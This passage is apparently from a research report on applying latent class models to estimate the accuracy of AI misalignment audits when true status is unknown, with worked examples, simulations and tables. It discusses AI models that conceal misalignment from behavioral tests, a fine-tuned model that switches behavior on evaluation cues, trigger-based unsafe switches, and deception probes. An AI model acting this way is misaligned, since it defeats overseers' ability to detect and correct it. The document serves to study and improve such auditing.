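| 0.053 (true) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.099 | 25% | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| 0.114 | 30% | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.58 |

Schoneberg and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses three tests anyway. It starts with guesses for the error rates and the dependence. It estimates the error rates with the dependence held fixed, uses those rates to assign each case to a class and recalculate the dependence, and repeats both steps until the results settle. This makes the calculation possible but adds no information about which row of the table is right, so the answer can depend on the starting guesses. Schoneberg and colleagues found their method less precise than a Bayesian alternative when the assumed dependence was wrong.

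### Different explanations for the same results

A fourth test would alert the auditor in the concealment example to the shared errors. Suppose the auditor adds a second interpretability tool, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.90, whose errors are independent of the other tests' errors. The auditor can apply the three-test formulas to each set of three tests. The two sets that contain both interpretability tools give a prevalence of 20%, while the two that contain both behavioral methods give 17.4%. Because these estimates differ, at least one pair of tests must be sharing errors.

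But the results don't show which pair it is. The true explanation is that the behavioral test and red-teaming miss the same misaligned AI models, and that the prevalence is 20%. A second explanation is that the two interpretability tools raise false alarms on the same aligned AI models, and that the prevalence is 17.4%. Each explanation has ten unknowns, including one covariance, and reproduces all 16 pattern totals exactly, so no amount of data from these four tests could show which is true. The behavioral test's sensitivity is 0.60 under the first explanation and 0.68 under the second.

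Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that this is a general problem. Assuming the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and with a small number of tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal the mistake. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports from earlier work that a random effect is typically very hard to distinguish from a finite mixture of subgroups with ten or fewer tests. The concealment example is a finite mixture of open and concealing subgroups. An auditor who fitted a random effect to it would probably not notice the error, even with several more tests than auditors are likely to run.

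Researchers have often first fitted a model that assumes the tests' errors are independent among people with the same disease status, then looked for pairs of tests that it fits poorly. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024) tested this practice in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*. They simulated four tests for a disease, the first two of which shared errors among people who had it. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of 504 combinations of sample size (500 to 5,000 people), disease prevalence, test accuracy and strength of the link between the first two tests' errors.

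The residual correlation plot, a common tool, shows the difference between the observed and predicted correlation for each pair of tests. It identified the linked pair in only 12.1% of data sets. In 64.9%, it flagged the third and fourth tests, whose errors were independent. Two other statistics did no better at finding the right pair, although they flagged the wrong one less often.

One of the simulated settings shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, and half of the people had the disease. The two linked tests agreed on 87% of people, and every other pair agreed on 82%. The independence model predicted 86% agreement for the linked tests, but only by overestimating their accuracy and distorting other estimates. As a result, it predicted only 79% agreement between the third and fourth tests, so the misfit appeared in a pair that had no link.

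The tools worked in a few settings. In one, the two unlinked tests were much more accurate than the linked ones, and the tools always identified the linked pair and never flagged the unlinked pair. But the independence model's estimates were already unbiased in that setting, so the correction was not needed.

A general check for poor fit did better than the search for a particular pair. The residual correlation plots showed some problem in 74.3% of data sets, but in only 58.5% of those with 500 people, so an auditor with a few hundred AI models could easily miss a serious link. The independence model overestimated the linked tests' sensitivities by a median of 0.094, and its 95% intervals contained the true values only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, that share fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

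Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest instead adding dependence terms one at a time and keeping those that most improve a score that rewards fit and penalizes complexity. This would not help in the four-test example, because both explanations fit equally well and have the same number of unknowns. It might help an auditor who could rule out shared false alarms on other grounds.

### How well the corrections work

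The corrections can help a great deal if the analyst knows which tests have linked errors. Keddie and colleagues simulated five tests on 500 people, half of them infected. Four were blood tests with linked errors, and the fifth was an independent culture test with a specificity of 99%. They generated 1,000 data sets for each of four patterns of dependence and analyzed them in five ways.

When the blood tests were linked among infected people, the independence model underestimated the specificity of culture, just as the estimate of the interpretability tool's specificity was too low in the concealment example. The independence model's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 8.3% of data sets, compared with 96.9% for a model with the correct random effect. Treating culture as perfect was worse, because the intervals never contained the true specificity of any test. Keddie and colleagues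 recommend allowing for dependence even when researchers are unsure that it exists. However, between 3% and 13% of the results from the most general version, with random effects in both classes, were unusable because the fitting procedure had not settled properly.

They also re-analyzed data from 320 patients in Thailand who had taken five tests for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. All five tests were positive for 69 patients. The independence model predicted 49 such patients, and a model with dependence among both infected and uninfected patients predicted 65. The choice of model also changed the estimated specificity of one blood test, which was 87% under independence, 84% with dependence among infected patients, 75% with dependence among uninfected patients, and 76% with both. The better fit is a reason to prefer the 76% estimate but does not prove it correct, because nobody knew which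 patients were truly infected.

The form of the dependence between tests also matters. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* compares a model with a single random effect to a multivariate probit model, which gives every pair of tests its own correlation. The study simulated five tests on 300 or 3,000 people, 20% of whom had the disease. The random-effect model performed acceptably when the correlations had the structure it assumes. When the correlations varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.65 among people with the disease, it performed badly and was sometimes worse than assuming independence. With five tests, it has only five values of b to reproduce ten correlations.

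Correlations between tests of AI models would probably vary, being strong between the two behavioral methods and weak between either of them and a linear probe. Estimating a separate correlation for each pair would therefore work better than using one random effect across all the tests, provided the auditor has enough tests. The study also found that dependence matters less when sensitivities are high, since almost every case with the condition tests positive anyway. An auditor can't rely on this if the tests miss many misaligned models.

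Allowing for dependence between tests can add little error even when the tests are independent. In simulations with independent tests and 300 people, the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity added up to 8.7 percentage points for the multivariate probit model and 8.8 for the independence model. With 3,000 people, the totals were 3.7 and 2.9. These multivariate probit results used starting assumptions that allowed both positive and negative correlations. When the assumptions forced every correlation to be positive, the model's total error with 300 people rose to between 12.1 and 14.0 points.

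Okkaoglu and colleagues (2026) tested log-linear models on data simulated from all three kinds of dependence model. Their 36 scenarios combined these three kinds with tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis or melioidosis, and with samples of 500, 2,000 or 5,000 people. Log-linear models that included dependence between the right pairs of tests generally had much less bias than the independence model, even when a different kind of model had generated the data.

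A model can fit badly and still give unbiased estimates. The independence model did so on the HIV data, probably because two of the four tests caught more than 99% of infections. In the tuberculosis results, the estimates were biased even though the analysts fitted exactly the model that had generated the data. With 2,000 children, it overestimated the sensitivity of culture by 0.07 on average, and the bias fell substantially with 5,000. Few auditors will have that many AI models to test, so their estimates may have large errors even if they describe the dependence between tests correctly.

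Okkaoglu and colleagues also tried including every pair and using shrinkage priors, starting assumptions that pull unneeded terms toward zero. With 2,000 people and the usual 95% criterion, this method always found the single linked pair in the HIV scenario, but it also reported 12% to 17% of the unlinked pairs as linked. It found just over half of the linked pairs for leishmaniasis and about half for tuberculosis. In the melioidosis scenario with links in both classes, it found only 13% to 15%. With 5,000 people in that scenario, roughly half of the fits did not converge.

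### Which links an auditor must know in advance

With three tests, an auditor has to know which tests share errors and how strongly. With four, the auditor can estimate how strongly one pair of tests shares errors, but must first specify the pair and whether the shared errors occur on misaligned or aligned AI models. With more tests, the auditor can estimate more of these links, though the simulations suggest that finding the right ones from the data alone remains unreliable.

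An auditor has one advantage over a doctor here, because some of the links between tests come from how people run them and can be removed. The behavioral test and red-teaming can use different judges, preferably from different developers. Whoever uses the interpretability tool can record its result before chatting with the audited model. Links caused by models recognizing that they are being tested are harder to remove, but an auditor can state in advance that this recognition is likely to link the behavioral test and red-teaming among misaligned models.

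The auditor would then need two more tests that do not depend on behavior and do not share errors with each other. Two linear probes trained on the same examples would be a poor choice because they could easily raise the same false alarms. Shared false alarms are the rival explanation that the data from the four tests cannot rule out. The auditor would have better reason to reject that explanation if the two added tests worked in different ways and were built by separate teams from separate examples.

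Bowkis and colleagues warn that groups of findings can be linked even when no two of them are, which even well-chosen terms for pairs of tests cannot represent. They also warn that links can change suddenly as AI models gain abilities. For example, a covariance estimated from AI models that rarely recognize tests would be too low for a new model that usually does, and the auditor would then put too much trust in clean results from both behavioral methods.

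## What the inferred class stands for

A latent class model splits the audited models into whichever two groups best account for the pattern totals. The calculation contains no definition of misalignment, so the analyst has to decide what to call each group. *Accuracy of parasitological and immunological tests for the screening of human schistosomiasis* states that, with two latent classes, researchers assume that one consists of people with the disease and the other of people without it. For AI models, the two classes might be cautious and incautious models rather than aligned and misaligned ones.

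### How the choice of tests defines the class

Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *All that glitters is not gold*, argue that the combination of tests implicitly defines the class. In their example, the aim is to find children who carry egg-producing females of the intestinal roundworm *Ascaris*. If researchers count eggs by two methods in separate stool samples, the class is roughly "eggs in the stool". If they apply both methods to the same sample, it becomes "eggs in this sample". An infected child whose sample happens to contain no eggs then counts as healthy, so both methods appear more sensitive. Adding an antibody test makes the same egg counts appear less sensitive, because the class now includes past infections, which egg counts can't detect.

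Denwood and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram with arrows from the target condition, through any intermediate states, to each test result. The inferred class is roughly the state at which the paths to the different tests branch. For a behavioral test and red-teaming, that state is "misbehaves when tested". An interpretability tool reads activations rather than behavior, so adding one should move the branching point back to misalignment itself. But the behavioral test and red-teaming still share part of their path, which Denwood and colleagues treat as a warning of conditional dependence. If that dependence is strong enough, the class can remain "misbehaves when tested" even with the tool included.

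Researchers can at least state what they take the class to mean. *Evaluation of the sensitivity and specificity of three diagnostic tests* combines two DNA tests and an antibody test for a bacterium in cattle and buffaloes. It defines an infected animal as one in which the bacterium has ever persisted long enough to produce a detectable immune response. An animal that recovered years ago therefore counts as infected, and a DNA test that correctly finds no bacteria in it is scored as missing a case.

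### Pepe and Janes's objection

Pepe and Janes argue that if nobody has defined the disease, a test's accuracy at detecting it isn't well defined either. Their hearing data show that the fitted class can differ greatly from the condition of interest. The latent class model gave people who failed all three hearing tests a 99% probability of being impaired, but only 63% of them were. It gave people who passed all three a probability of less than 1%, but 23% of them were impaired. The fitted probabilities suggested diagnosing anyone who failed at least two tests. That rule wrongly diagnosed 42% of the people with normal hearing and missed 30% of those with impaired hearing.

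The published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, concludes that researchers must justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear clinical definition of the disease and knowledge of the biology behind each test result. Both are harder to obtain for AI models. Defining misalignment as pursuing goals the developers did not intend leaves open whether an AI model that flatters its users is misaligned. Knowledge of how the tests work is also limited. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that behavioral evaluations do not explain the failures they find. If an AI model provides dangerous instructions when a user threatens to delete it, the transcript does not show which components failed or why. Interpretability tools examine those components, but an auditor may still not know what a probe's score measures.

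Denwood and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same problem. They would start from the desired definition, choose tests that match it, and keep using latent class models. This is reasonable for roundworms, whose life cycle is understood well enough to diagram. An auditor who drew the same kind of diagram for misalignment would have to guess at most of the connections.

### When concealment is complete

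In the earlier example, partial concealment made the behavioral test and red-teaming miss many of the same AI models. Suppose instead that concealment is perfect. Of 10,000 audited models, 1,000 are openly misaligned, 1,000 conceal their misalignment and 8,000 are aligned. The interpretability tool flags 70% of both misaligned groups and 10% of aligned models. The behavioral test flags 80% of openly misaligned models and 5% of both concealing and aligned models. For red-teaming, these rates are 90% and 15%. Within each group, all errors are independent. The patterns again list the interpretability tool first, then the behavioral test, then red-teaming.

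| Pattern | Open (hidden) | Concealing (hidden) | Aligned (hidden) | Total (visible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 504 | 5 | 6 | 515 |
| 110 | 56 | 30 | 34 | 120 |
| 101 | 126 | 100 | 114 | 340 |
| 100 | 14 | 565 | 646 | 1,225 |
| 011 | 216 | 2 | 54 | 272 |
| 010 | 24 | 13 | 306 | 343 |
| 001 | 54 | 43 | 1,026 | 1,123 |
| 000 | 6 | 242 | 5,814 | 6,062 |

The three-test formulas fit these totals exactly, apart from rounding, and give:

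| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 20% | 10% |
| Interpretability tool's sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interpretability tool's specificity | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Behavioral test's sensitivity | 0.425 | 0.80 |
| Behavioral test's specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Red-teaming's sensitivity | 0.525 | 0.90 |
| Red-teaming's specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Every estimate is correct if the target condition is open misalignment. Among the other 9,000 audited models, the behavioral test and red-teaming each flag concealing and aligned models at the same rate, so the tool's result does not help predict theirs. Conditional independence therefore holds exactly when the models are split into openly misaligned ones and all others, and the calculation finds that split. It counts the tool's 700 correct detections of concealing models as false alarms, along with the tool's 800 actual false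 alarms.

This reverses the ranking of the tests. The tool has a true J of 0.60 and the other two tests each have 0.375, but the estimates are 0.53 for the tool and 0.75 for each of the others. Of the 1,225 audited models that only the tool flags, 47% are misaligned, but the fitted latent class model gives each one a probability of about 1% of being misaligned. It also estimates that 6 of the 6,062 models that pass all three tests are misaligned, when the true number is 248.

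With partial concealment, a fourth test produced conflicting estimates, which signaled a problem. Here, further behavior-based tests would support the same wrong answer if they also failed to distinguish concealing models from aligned ones. An auditor with the tool and nine such tests would have 1,023 free proportions and 21 unknowns. The auditor could use the other 1,002 proportions to check the fit and would find no conflict.

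### What behavioral tests cannot distinguish

A theorem published in 2026 states this limit more generally for AI models that can pick up cues that they are being evaluated. If two hypotheses about such a model's alignment predict different behavior only in situations the evaluation cannot produce, any set of test results is equally probable under both, because a transcript's probability depends only on how likely each action in it was. No analysis of the results can therefore favor one hypothesis over the other, however many transcripts the evaluation produces.

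The theorem follows almost immediately once one grants that two such hypotheses exist, and it does not imply that an AI model that passes its tests is probably deceptive. An accompanying demonstration shows that an AI model can behave in this way. Ordinary fine-tuning taught a small Llama model to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model printed the right label for every held-out prompt. When the announcements were reworded, it did so only 16% of the time and often printed no valid label at all. The switch was easy to train but depended heavily on the exact wording, so an auditor might expose a switch this fragile by varying the cues.

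Latent class models have the same limit. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) note in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that if two classes produce identical results, their sizes can vary freely as long as their total stays the same. In the example, behavior-based tests alone therefore can't determine whether none, some or all of the 9,000 audited models are concealing.

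However, misaligned models may sometimes slip up. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) analyzes AI models with an internal switch that makes them unsafe on inputs that are rare in testing but common in use. If one test prompt in 10,000 triggers the switch, 1,000 random prompts have only about a 10% chance of including a trigger, and a 95% chance takes about 30,000 prompts. Suppose also that half of the inputs in real use trigger the switch, and that it always causes harm when triggered. Srivastava proves that in the worst case, any estimate of the risk based on those 1,000 prompts will be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average. Choosing each prompt in light of earlier answers doesn't solve the problem in the worst case either. These results concern AI models constructed to be as hard to test as possible, and Srivastava does not claim that ordinary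 training produces them.

Internal evidence can get past this barrier if the AI model's computations differ when its behavior does not. Srivastava considers a probe that reads the internals on inputs from real use and reports whether the switch is on. The corrected estimate of how often it is on is

share = (probe's flag rate − false positive rate) ÷ J

The number of inputs needed for a given precision is proportional to 1/J², so a probe with half the J needs four times as many. But the correction requires the probe's error rates, which the auditor is trying to find out. The same formula applies to the share of audited models that are misaligned. In the complete-concealment example, the tool's true error rates give (0.22 − 0.10) ÷ 0.60 = 20%. The rates from the fitted latent class model give (0.22 − 0.167) ÷ 0.533 = 10%. This repeats the original mistake and might seem to confirm the mistaken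 estimate.

### Finding a third class

More internal tests would help if their errors were independent. Suppose the auditor adds a second interpretability tool that flags 60% of both misaligned groups and 10% of aligned models. Any set of three tests that includes both tools gives a prevalence of 20% and the correct sensitivity for the behavior-based test in the set. The sets that include both behavior-based tests still give a prevalence of 10%. As with partial concealment, the auditor cannot tell which tests are causing the conflict, because shared false alarms by the two tools would fit the totals equally well.

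With a third independent tool, the auditor could apply the formulas to the three tools alone and get 20%. The auditor could also fit a latent class model with three classes to all the tests, but four tests would be too few. Three classes and four tests have 14 unknowns and 15 free proportions, but Allman and colleagues cite a finding by Goodman that changing the unknowns can change the proportions in only 13 independent ways. Infinitely many solutions therefore fit equally well.

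Allman and colleagues prove that r classes are generally identifiable, apart from their names, if the number of yes-or-no tests is at least

2 × ⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. This gives three tests for two classes and five for three or four classes. The proof combines the tests into three composite tests and applies a theorem by Kruskal. Each composite scores its number of possible result patterns, up to a maximum of r, and the scores must add up to at least 2r + 2. For three classes the target is eight. Five tests in groups of two, two and one score 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, while four tests can score only 7.

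"Generally" allows for exceptions, which can arise when classes share the same flag rates, as they do in this example. The three tools flag open and concealing models equally often, so only the behavioral test and red-teaming can separate those two groups, and two tests are not enough. The auditor would correctly find 8,000 aligned models but would need a third behavior-based test to tell how many of the rest were concealing. With two tools and three behavior-based tests, the auditor could identify the open models but not the size of the concealing group, which could be 500 or 2,000 as easily as 1,000. For complete concealment, then, having three independent internal tests matters more than having five tests in total.

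Even a precise estimate of the third class does not establish whether the models in it are misaligned. The results would show 1,000 audited models that the tools flag often but that behave like aligned models. They might be concealing their misalignment, or they might be aligned models with some harmless trait that sets off all three tools, such as having been trained on a lot of text about deception. The prevalence of misalignment would be 20% in the first case and 10% in the second, but the test results would be identical, so the auditor would have to investigate some of these models by other means. Allman and colleagues also assume that the number of classes is known, which an auditor cannot take for granted.

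### Degrees and kinds of misalignment

Another of Pepe and Janes's criticisms is that most diseases come in degrees. Erosheva and Joutard, in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*, respond with a mixed-membership model, in which a person can belong partly to the diseased class and partly to the healthy one. If g is the degree of membership in the diseased class, then

probability of a flag = g × sensitivity + (1 − g) × false positive rate

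In the original running example, the interpretability tool would have a 28% chance of flagging an AI model with a g of 0.3, and the behavioral test would have a 21.5% chance. A g of 0.3 could describe an AI model that is misaligned only in some situations. Erosheva and Joutard's full version also includes people whom every test classifies correctly, because they are clearly sick or clearly healthy.

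The simulation used six tests, each with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, to compare four statistical models. The results below are for 4,000 people whose data came from the mixed-membership model. A lower misfit score means a closer fit.

| Statistical model fitted | Misfit | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes, independent errors | 328 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Two classes with a random effect | 270 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
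| Two classes plus clear cases | 53 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Mixed membership plus clear cases | 51 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The last two models fit almost equally well, but their sensitivity estimates differ by 0.07. The random-effects model fits far worse, but its estimate is the closest to the true sensitivity. Even the model that generated the data underestimates the true sensitivity.

The same disagreement appeared in real data on 4,583 women who had taken six tests for chlamydia. The random-effects, clear-cases and mixed-membership models all fitted reasonably well, but their estimates of one test's sensitivity were 0.78, 0.89 and 0.91 respectively. Erosheva and Joutard recommend fitting several models and checking how much the conclusions depend on the choice of model. An auditor who reported only the best-fitting model would hide most of the uncertainty.

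Degrees of membership would not solve the problem of complete concealment. The interpretability tool classifies a concealing model as fully misaligned, while the behavioral tests classify it as fully aligned, and no single value of g can represent both results. A concealing model differs in kind from an openly misaligned one, so the analyst would still need a third class.

Misalignment may come in many kinds. AuditBench alone has 14 hidden behaviors. If each behavior had its own class and aligned models had another, an auditor would need nine tests under the rule of Allman and colleagues, and possibly more if several behaviors produce the same flag rates. The auditor could instead analyze one kind at a time, such as flattery, with tests chosen to detect it. That would come closer to the clear definition that Pepe and Janes ask for. But an AI model with a kind of misalignment that nobody had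 thought to list might then pass as aligned in every analysis.

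## How many models and repeated runs are needed

The running example uses 10,000 audited models so that chance variation barely affects the arithmetic, but a real auditor may have only a few dozen. Rerunning each test or scoring thousands of answers produces more data, but each extra run or answer usually adds much less information than a new model would.

### What counts as one case

In an AI audit, a case could be a single answer, a checkpoint (a saved stage of training), a fine-tuned variant or a separately developed AI model. The choice changes what sensitivity means:

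| Case | What a test's sensitivity measures |
|---|---|
| Single answer | Share of deceptive answers it flags |
| Checkpoint | Share of misaligned stages it flags in one training run |
| Fine-tuned variant | Share of misaligned variants it flags among those of one base model |
| Separately developed AI model | Share of misaligned AI models it flags |

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a test of deception in software work, gave 720 tasks to each of seven AI models and collected 5,040 answers. Its main measure is the share of answers that are deceptive. Researchers could treat all 5,040 answers as cases when evaluating a detector of deceptive answers, but they would have only seven cases, one per model, when evaluating a test for misaligned models.

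A probe that classifies individual answers accurately can still fail to tell a misaligned model from an honest one. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones, and the best were right more than 90% of the time. Suppose a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, and an auditor scores 100 answers from each model. An honest model averages 5 flags, and a misaligned model that deceives in one answer out of 100 averages 5.85. Chance typically shifts these counts by about two, so no cutoff on the number of flags separates the two models well.

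A much weaker probe could do better on a model that deceives half the time. If the probe flags 60% of deceptive answers and 30% of honest ones, that model gets an average of 45 flags per 100 answers, and an honest model gets 30. A cutoff of 38 flags would catch about 93% of such deceptive models and wrongly flag about 5% of honest ones, if the probe's errors on different answers are independent.

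*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) points out that work on detecting deception assumes an AI model "knows" its true goals differ from its stated behavior. A misaligned model with no such difference could answer sincerely, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag it.

Tests of whole models and tests of individual answers also need different labels. The honesty benchmark MASK checks each answer against one proposition, so an answer that invents other details can count as honest. Smith and colleagues consider this a smaller problem for comparing the overall honesty of AI models, which was MASK's original purpose, than for testing a detector on individual answers.

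### The running example with 56 models

If an auditor applied the three tests in the running example to 56 models, as many as AuditBench contains, about 11 would be misaligned. The expected number with each pattern of results would be:

| 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 32.8 |

Even if the auditor knew which models were misaligned, the estimate of the interpretability tool's sensitivity would be rough. Its 95% margin of error would be

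1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 11.2) = 0.27

or 27 percentage points either way. This formula is itself unreliable for so few cases. If the tool caught 8 of 11 misaligned models, an exact 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 39% to 94%.

The estimate is much less stable when true status is unknown. Suppose the auditor sees the expected totals rounded to whole models: 4, 1, 3, 4, 2, 2, 7 and 33. The three-test formulas still give the tool a sensitivity of 0.70. But the estimate would be 0.89 if the tool had also flagged one of the two models with pattern 011, or 0.51 if it had instead cleared one of the four models with pattern 111. These two patterns affect the estimate so strongly because they record how the tool performs on models that both other tests flag.

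The usual large-sample approximation puts the margin at about 46 points, which leaves almost any useful sensitivity possible. The next table applies the same approximation to larger audits, assuming that all the tests err independently:

| Prevalence | Margin for the tool's sensitivity | Models needed if status is known | Models needed if status is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 400 | 1,200 |
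| 20% | 5 points | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| 5% | 10 points | 1,600 | 7,100 |
| 5% | 5 points | 6,500 | 28,400 |

Veterinary researchers face similar numbers. In *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, Rydevik, Innocent and McKendrick (2018) planned a trial of a tuberculosis test for vaccinated cattle. Earlier work indicated that the test would need a specificity of 99.85% to be worth using, because false alarms are costly when few animals are infected. They simulated two-group designs with between 10,000 and 100,000 animals. They warn that common formulas give sample sizes that are too small, because they assume that the observed error rate will equal the true rate.

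Estimates from small samples are especially unreliable when the tests share errors. *Latent Class Analysis* simulated five tests on 250 people, 8% of whom were infected. When a random effect linked the tests, the average error in the estimated sensitivities ranged from 0.4 too low to 0.2 too high. In one simulated data set, the estimated prevalence was 37.5%. Different latent class models often agreed in this setting, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

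A small audit also makes it hard to check the assumptions. Standard tests of fit become unreliable when the expected count for a pattern is below five, and with 56 models, six of the eight patterns are below that threshold. Adding a fourth test would spread the same 56 models over 16 patterns.

### Related AI models

All these calculations treat the audited models as independent, but the AuditBench models are not, because they include four models for each of 14 planted behaviors, all built on one base model. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator agent of Sheshadri and colleagues succeeded in 60 of 64 audits of models that cared strongly about animal welfare, but in only 17 of 64 audits of models that deferred to users. Success on one model is therefore some evidence of how the agent will do on others with the same behavior.

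Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect. For groups of n cases whose results have a correlation of ρ,

design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

The effective sample size is the number of cases divided by the design effect. If results on the four versions of a behavior had a correlation of 0.5, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 56 models would count as about 22 independent ones. With a correlation of one, they would count as 14. Neither figure accounts for the shared base model. Testing more Llama variants, however many, cannot show how well a test works on AI models with a different origin.

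*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) studies relationships of this kind among 38 language models. It calculates its 95% intervals by resampling whole models, which avoids treating each answer as independent. It also tries PhyloLM, a method that infers the ancestry of language models from the first few characters of their replies. An auditor could use such a method to find related models and then resample each family as a unit.

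### What ten ratings are worth

Rerunning a test is usually easier than finding another AI model to audit. Zhang and Martinez measured how much information repeated runs add, using seven AI judges and 42 combinations of judge, prompt and question set.

The judges were open-weight models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Each rated 250 answers ten times under each of three prompts, which produced 52,500 judgments. The prompts were the benchmark's own, the one without a reference answer, and one that also asked how difficult the answer was to check. About half of the 150 answers from the benchmark's balanced split were correct, compared with 24 of the 100 from a harder split.

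If the ten ratings of an answer were independent, averaging them would remove most of a judge's random errors. Instead, a judge that wrongly accepted an answer once usually accepted it again. The design effect shows how little the repetition added. These figures are for five of the judges, using the benchmark's own prompt on the balanced split:

| Judge | Correlation between ratings | Independent ratings that ten are worth | Limit for any number of ratings |
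|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.50 | 1.81 | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.72 | 1.34 | 1.39 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.88 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.89 | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The limit is one divided by the correlation. Across all judges and prompts on the balanced split, ten ratings were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. The correlation had no apparent connection with judge size, and the judges' own difficulty ratings explained at most 35% of the excess variation.

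Consistency can easily be mistaken for accuracy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 AI judges on about 541,000 judgments. Two of the judges almost always repeated their verdicts, with a test–retest reliability above 0.95, but were severely biased by the order in which the answers appeared.

A latent class model that assumes independence leads to the same mistake. The standard version for repeated ratings assumes that the number of acceptances follows one binomial distribution for correct answers and another for incorrect ones. In practice, the judge accepted most answers nearly every time or almost never, so the standard model produced a low estimate of the judge's error rate.

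It underestimated the total error rate (false acceptances plus false rejections) in all 42 settings, by a median of 0.31. Its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate, the share of incorrect answers that the judge accepted, missed the true value in every setting.

### Allowing for repeated errors

Zhang and Martinez correct for this with a beta-binomial model, which gives each answer its own probability of acceptance. These probabilities follow a beta distribution around the judge's average for correct or incorrect answers, and one extra parameter, the correlation ρ, sets how much they vary. The model reduces to the standard one when ρ is zero, while a ρ close to one means that the judge gives almost every answer the same verdict every time.

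With ρ unknown, an analyst needs at least four ratings per answer, and four are not always enough. For example, both sets of values below predict the same results from four ratings:

| Quantity | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 50% | 25% |
| False acceptance rate | 15% | 38% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A fifth rating distinguishes them. Zhang and Martinez prove that five ratings are enough for almost all possible values, but if a correlation is exactly one, no number of ratings is enough to recover the error rates.

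The correction greatly improved the intervals. The table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the value calculated from the human labels:

| Quantity | Standard, balanced split | Beta-binomial, balanced split | Standard, hard split | Beta-binomial, hard split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of correct answers | 62% | 90% | 52% | 90% |
| False acceptance rate | 0% | 90% | 0% | 57% |
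| False rejection rate | 24% | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Most of the remaining failures came from the seven settings where the judge's J was zero or negative. In the other 35 settings, the intervals contained the false acceptance rate 31 times and the false rejection rate every time.

The new intervals succeeded partly because they were very wide. For the false acceptance rate on the balanced split, their average width was 53 percentage points, compared with 4 for the standard model. The wider intervals reflect the uncertainty more accurately, but an auditor could do little with an interval that covers half the possible range.

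The correction also leaves a large bias when ratings are highly correlated. Zhang and Martinez simulated 250 answers with ten ratings each and a true total error rate of 0.25:

| Correlation | Standard model's estimate | Beta-binomial estimate | Beta-binomial intervals containing 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 95% |
| 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 88% |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 56% |
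| 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 36% |

Twenty ratings gave almost the same results as ten. The correlations measured on the balanced split ran from 0.50 to 0.93, which puts many real judges in the range where the correction removes only part of the bias. The intervals in this simulation came from a faster fitting method than the one used on the real judgments, so the two sets of coverage figures are not directly comparable.

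Majority voting also helps less as the correlation rises. With independent ratings, a majority vote of ten classified 99.6% of the simulated answers correctly, compared with 86.3% for a single rating. With a correlation of 0.90, the vote and the single rating both classified 86.5% correctly.

### How much Youden's J and a few labels matter

How well the beta-binomial model recovered the truth depended strongly on J. The AUROC here is for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones:

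| Judge's J | Settings | AUROC | Average error in prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.335 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.120 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 13 | 0.85 | 0.046 |
| Above 0.8 | 10 | 0.96 | 0.027 |

The rank correlation between J and AUROC was 0.96, so a test needs to be more than slightly better than chance. The three tests in the running example have J values between 0.55 and 0.65, but real tests for misalignment may have much lower values.

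Zhang and Martinez then supplied the true status of 10% of the answers. The average error in the estimated prevalence fell from 0.122 to 0.027 where J was positive, and from 0.273 to 0.040 where it was zero or negative. They chose the labeled answers to match the sample's mix of correct and incorrect answers, which made the labels look somewhat more useful than randomly chosen ones would be.

The labels did not help rank individual answers. Where J was positive, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.75 with labels. The version with labels does not assume that J is positive, so with few labels and a weak judge it sometimes ranked the answers in reverse. Labels also can't help when a judge rates answers the same way whether or not they are correct.

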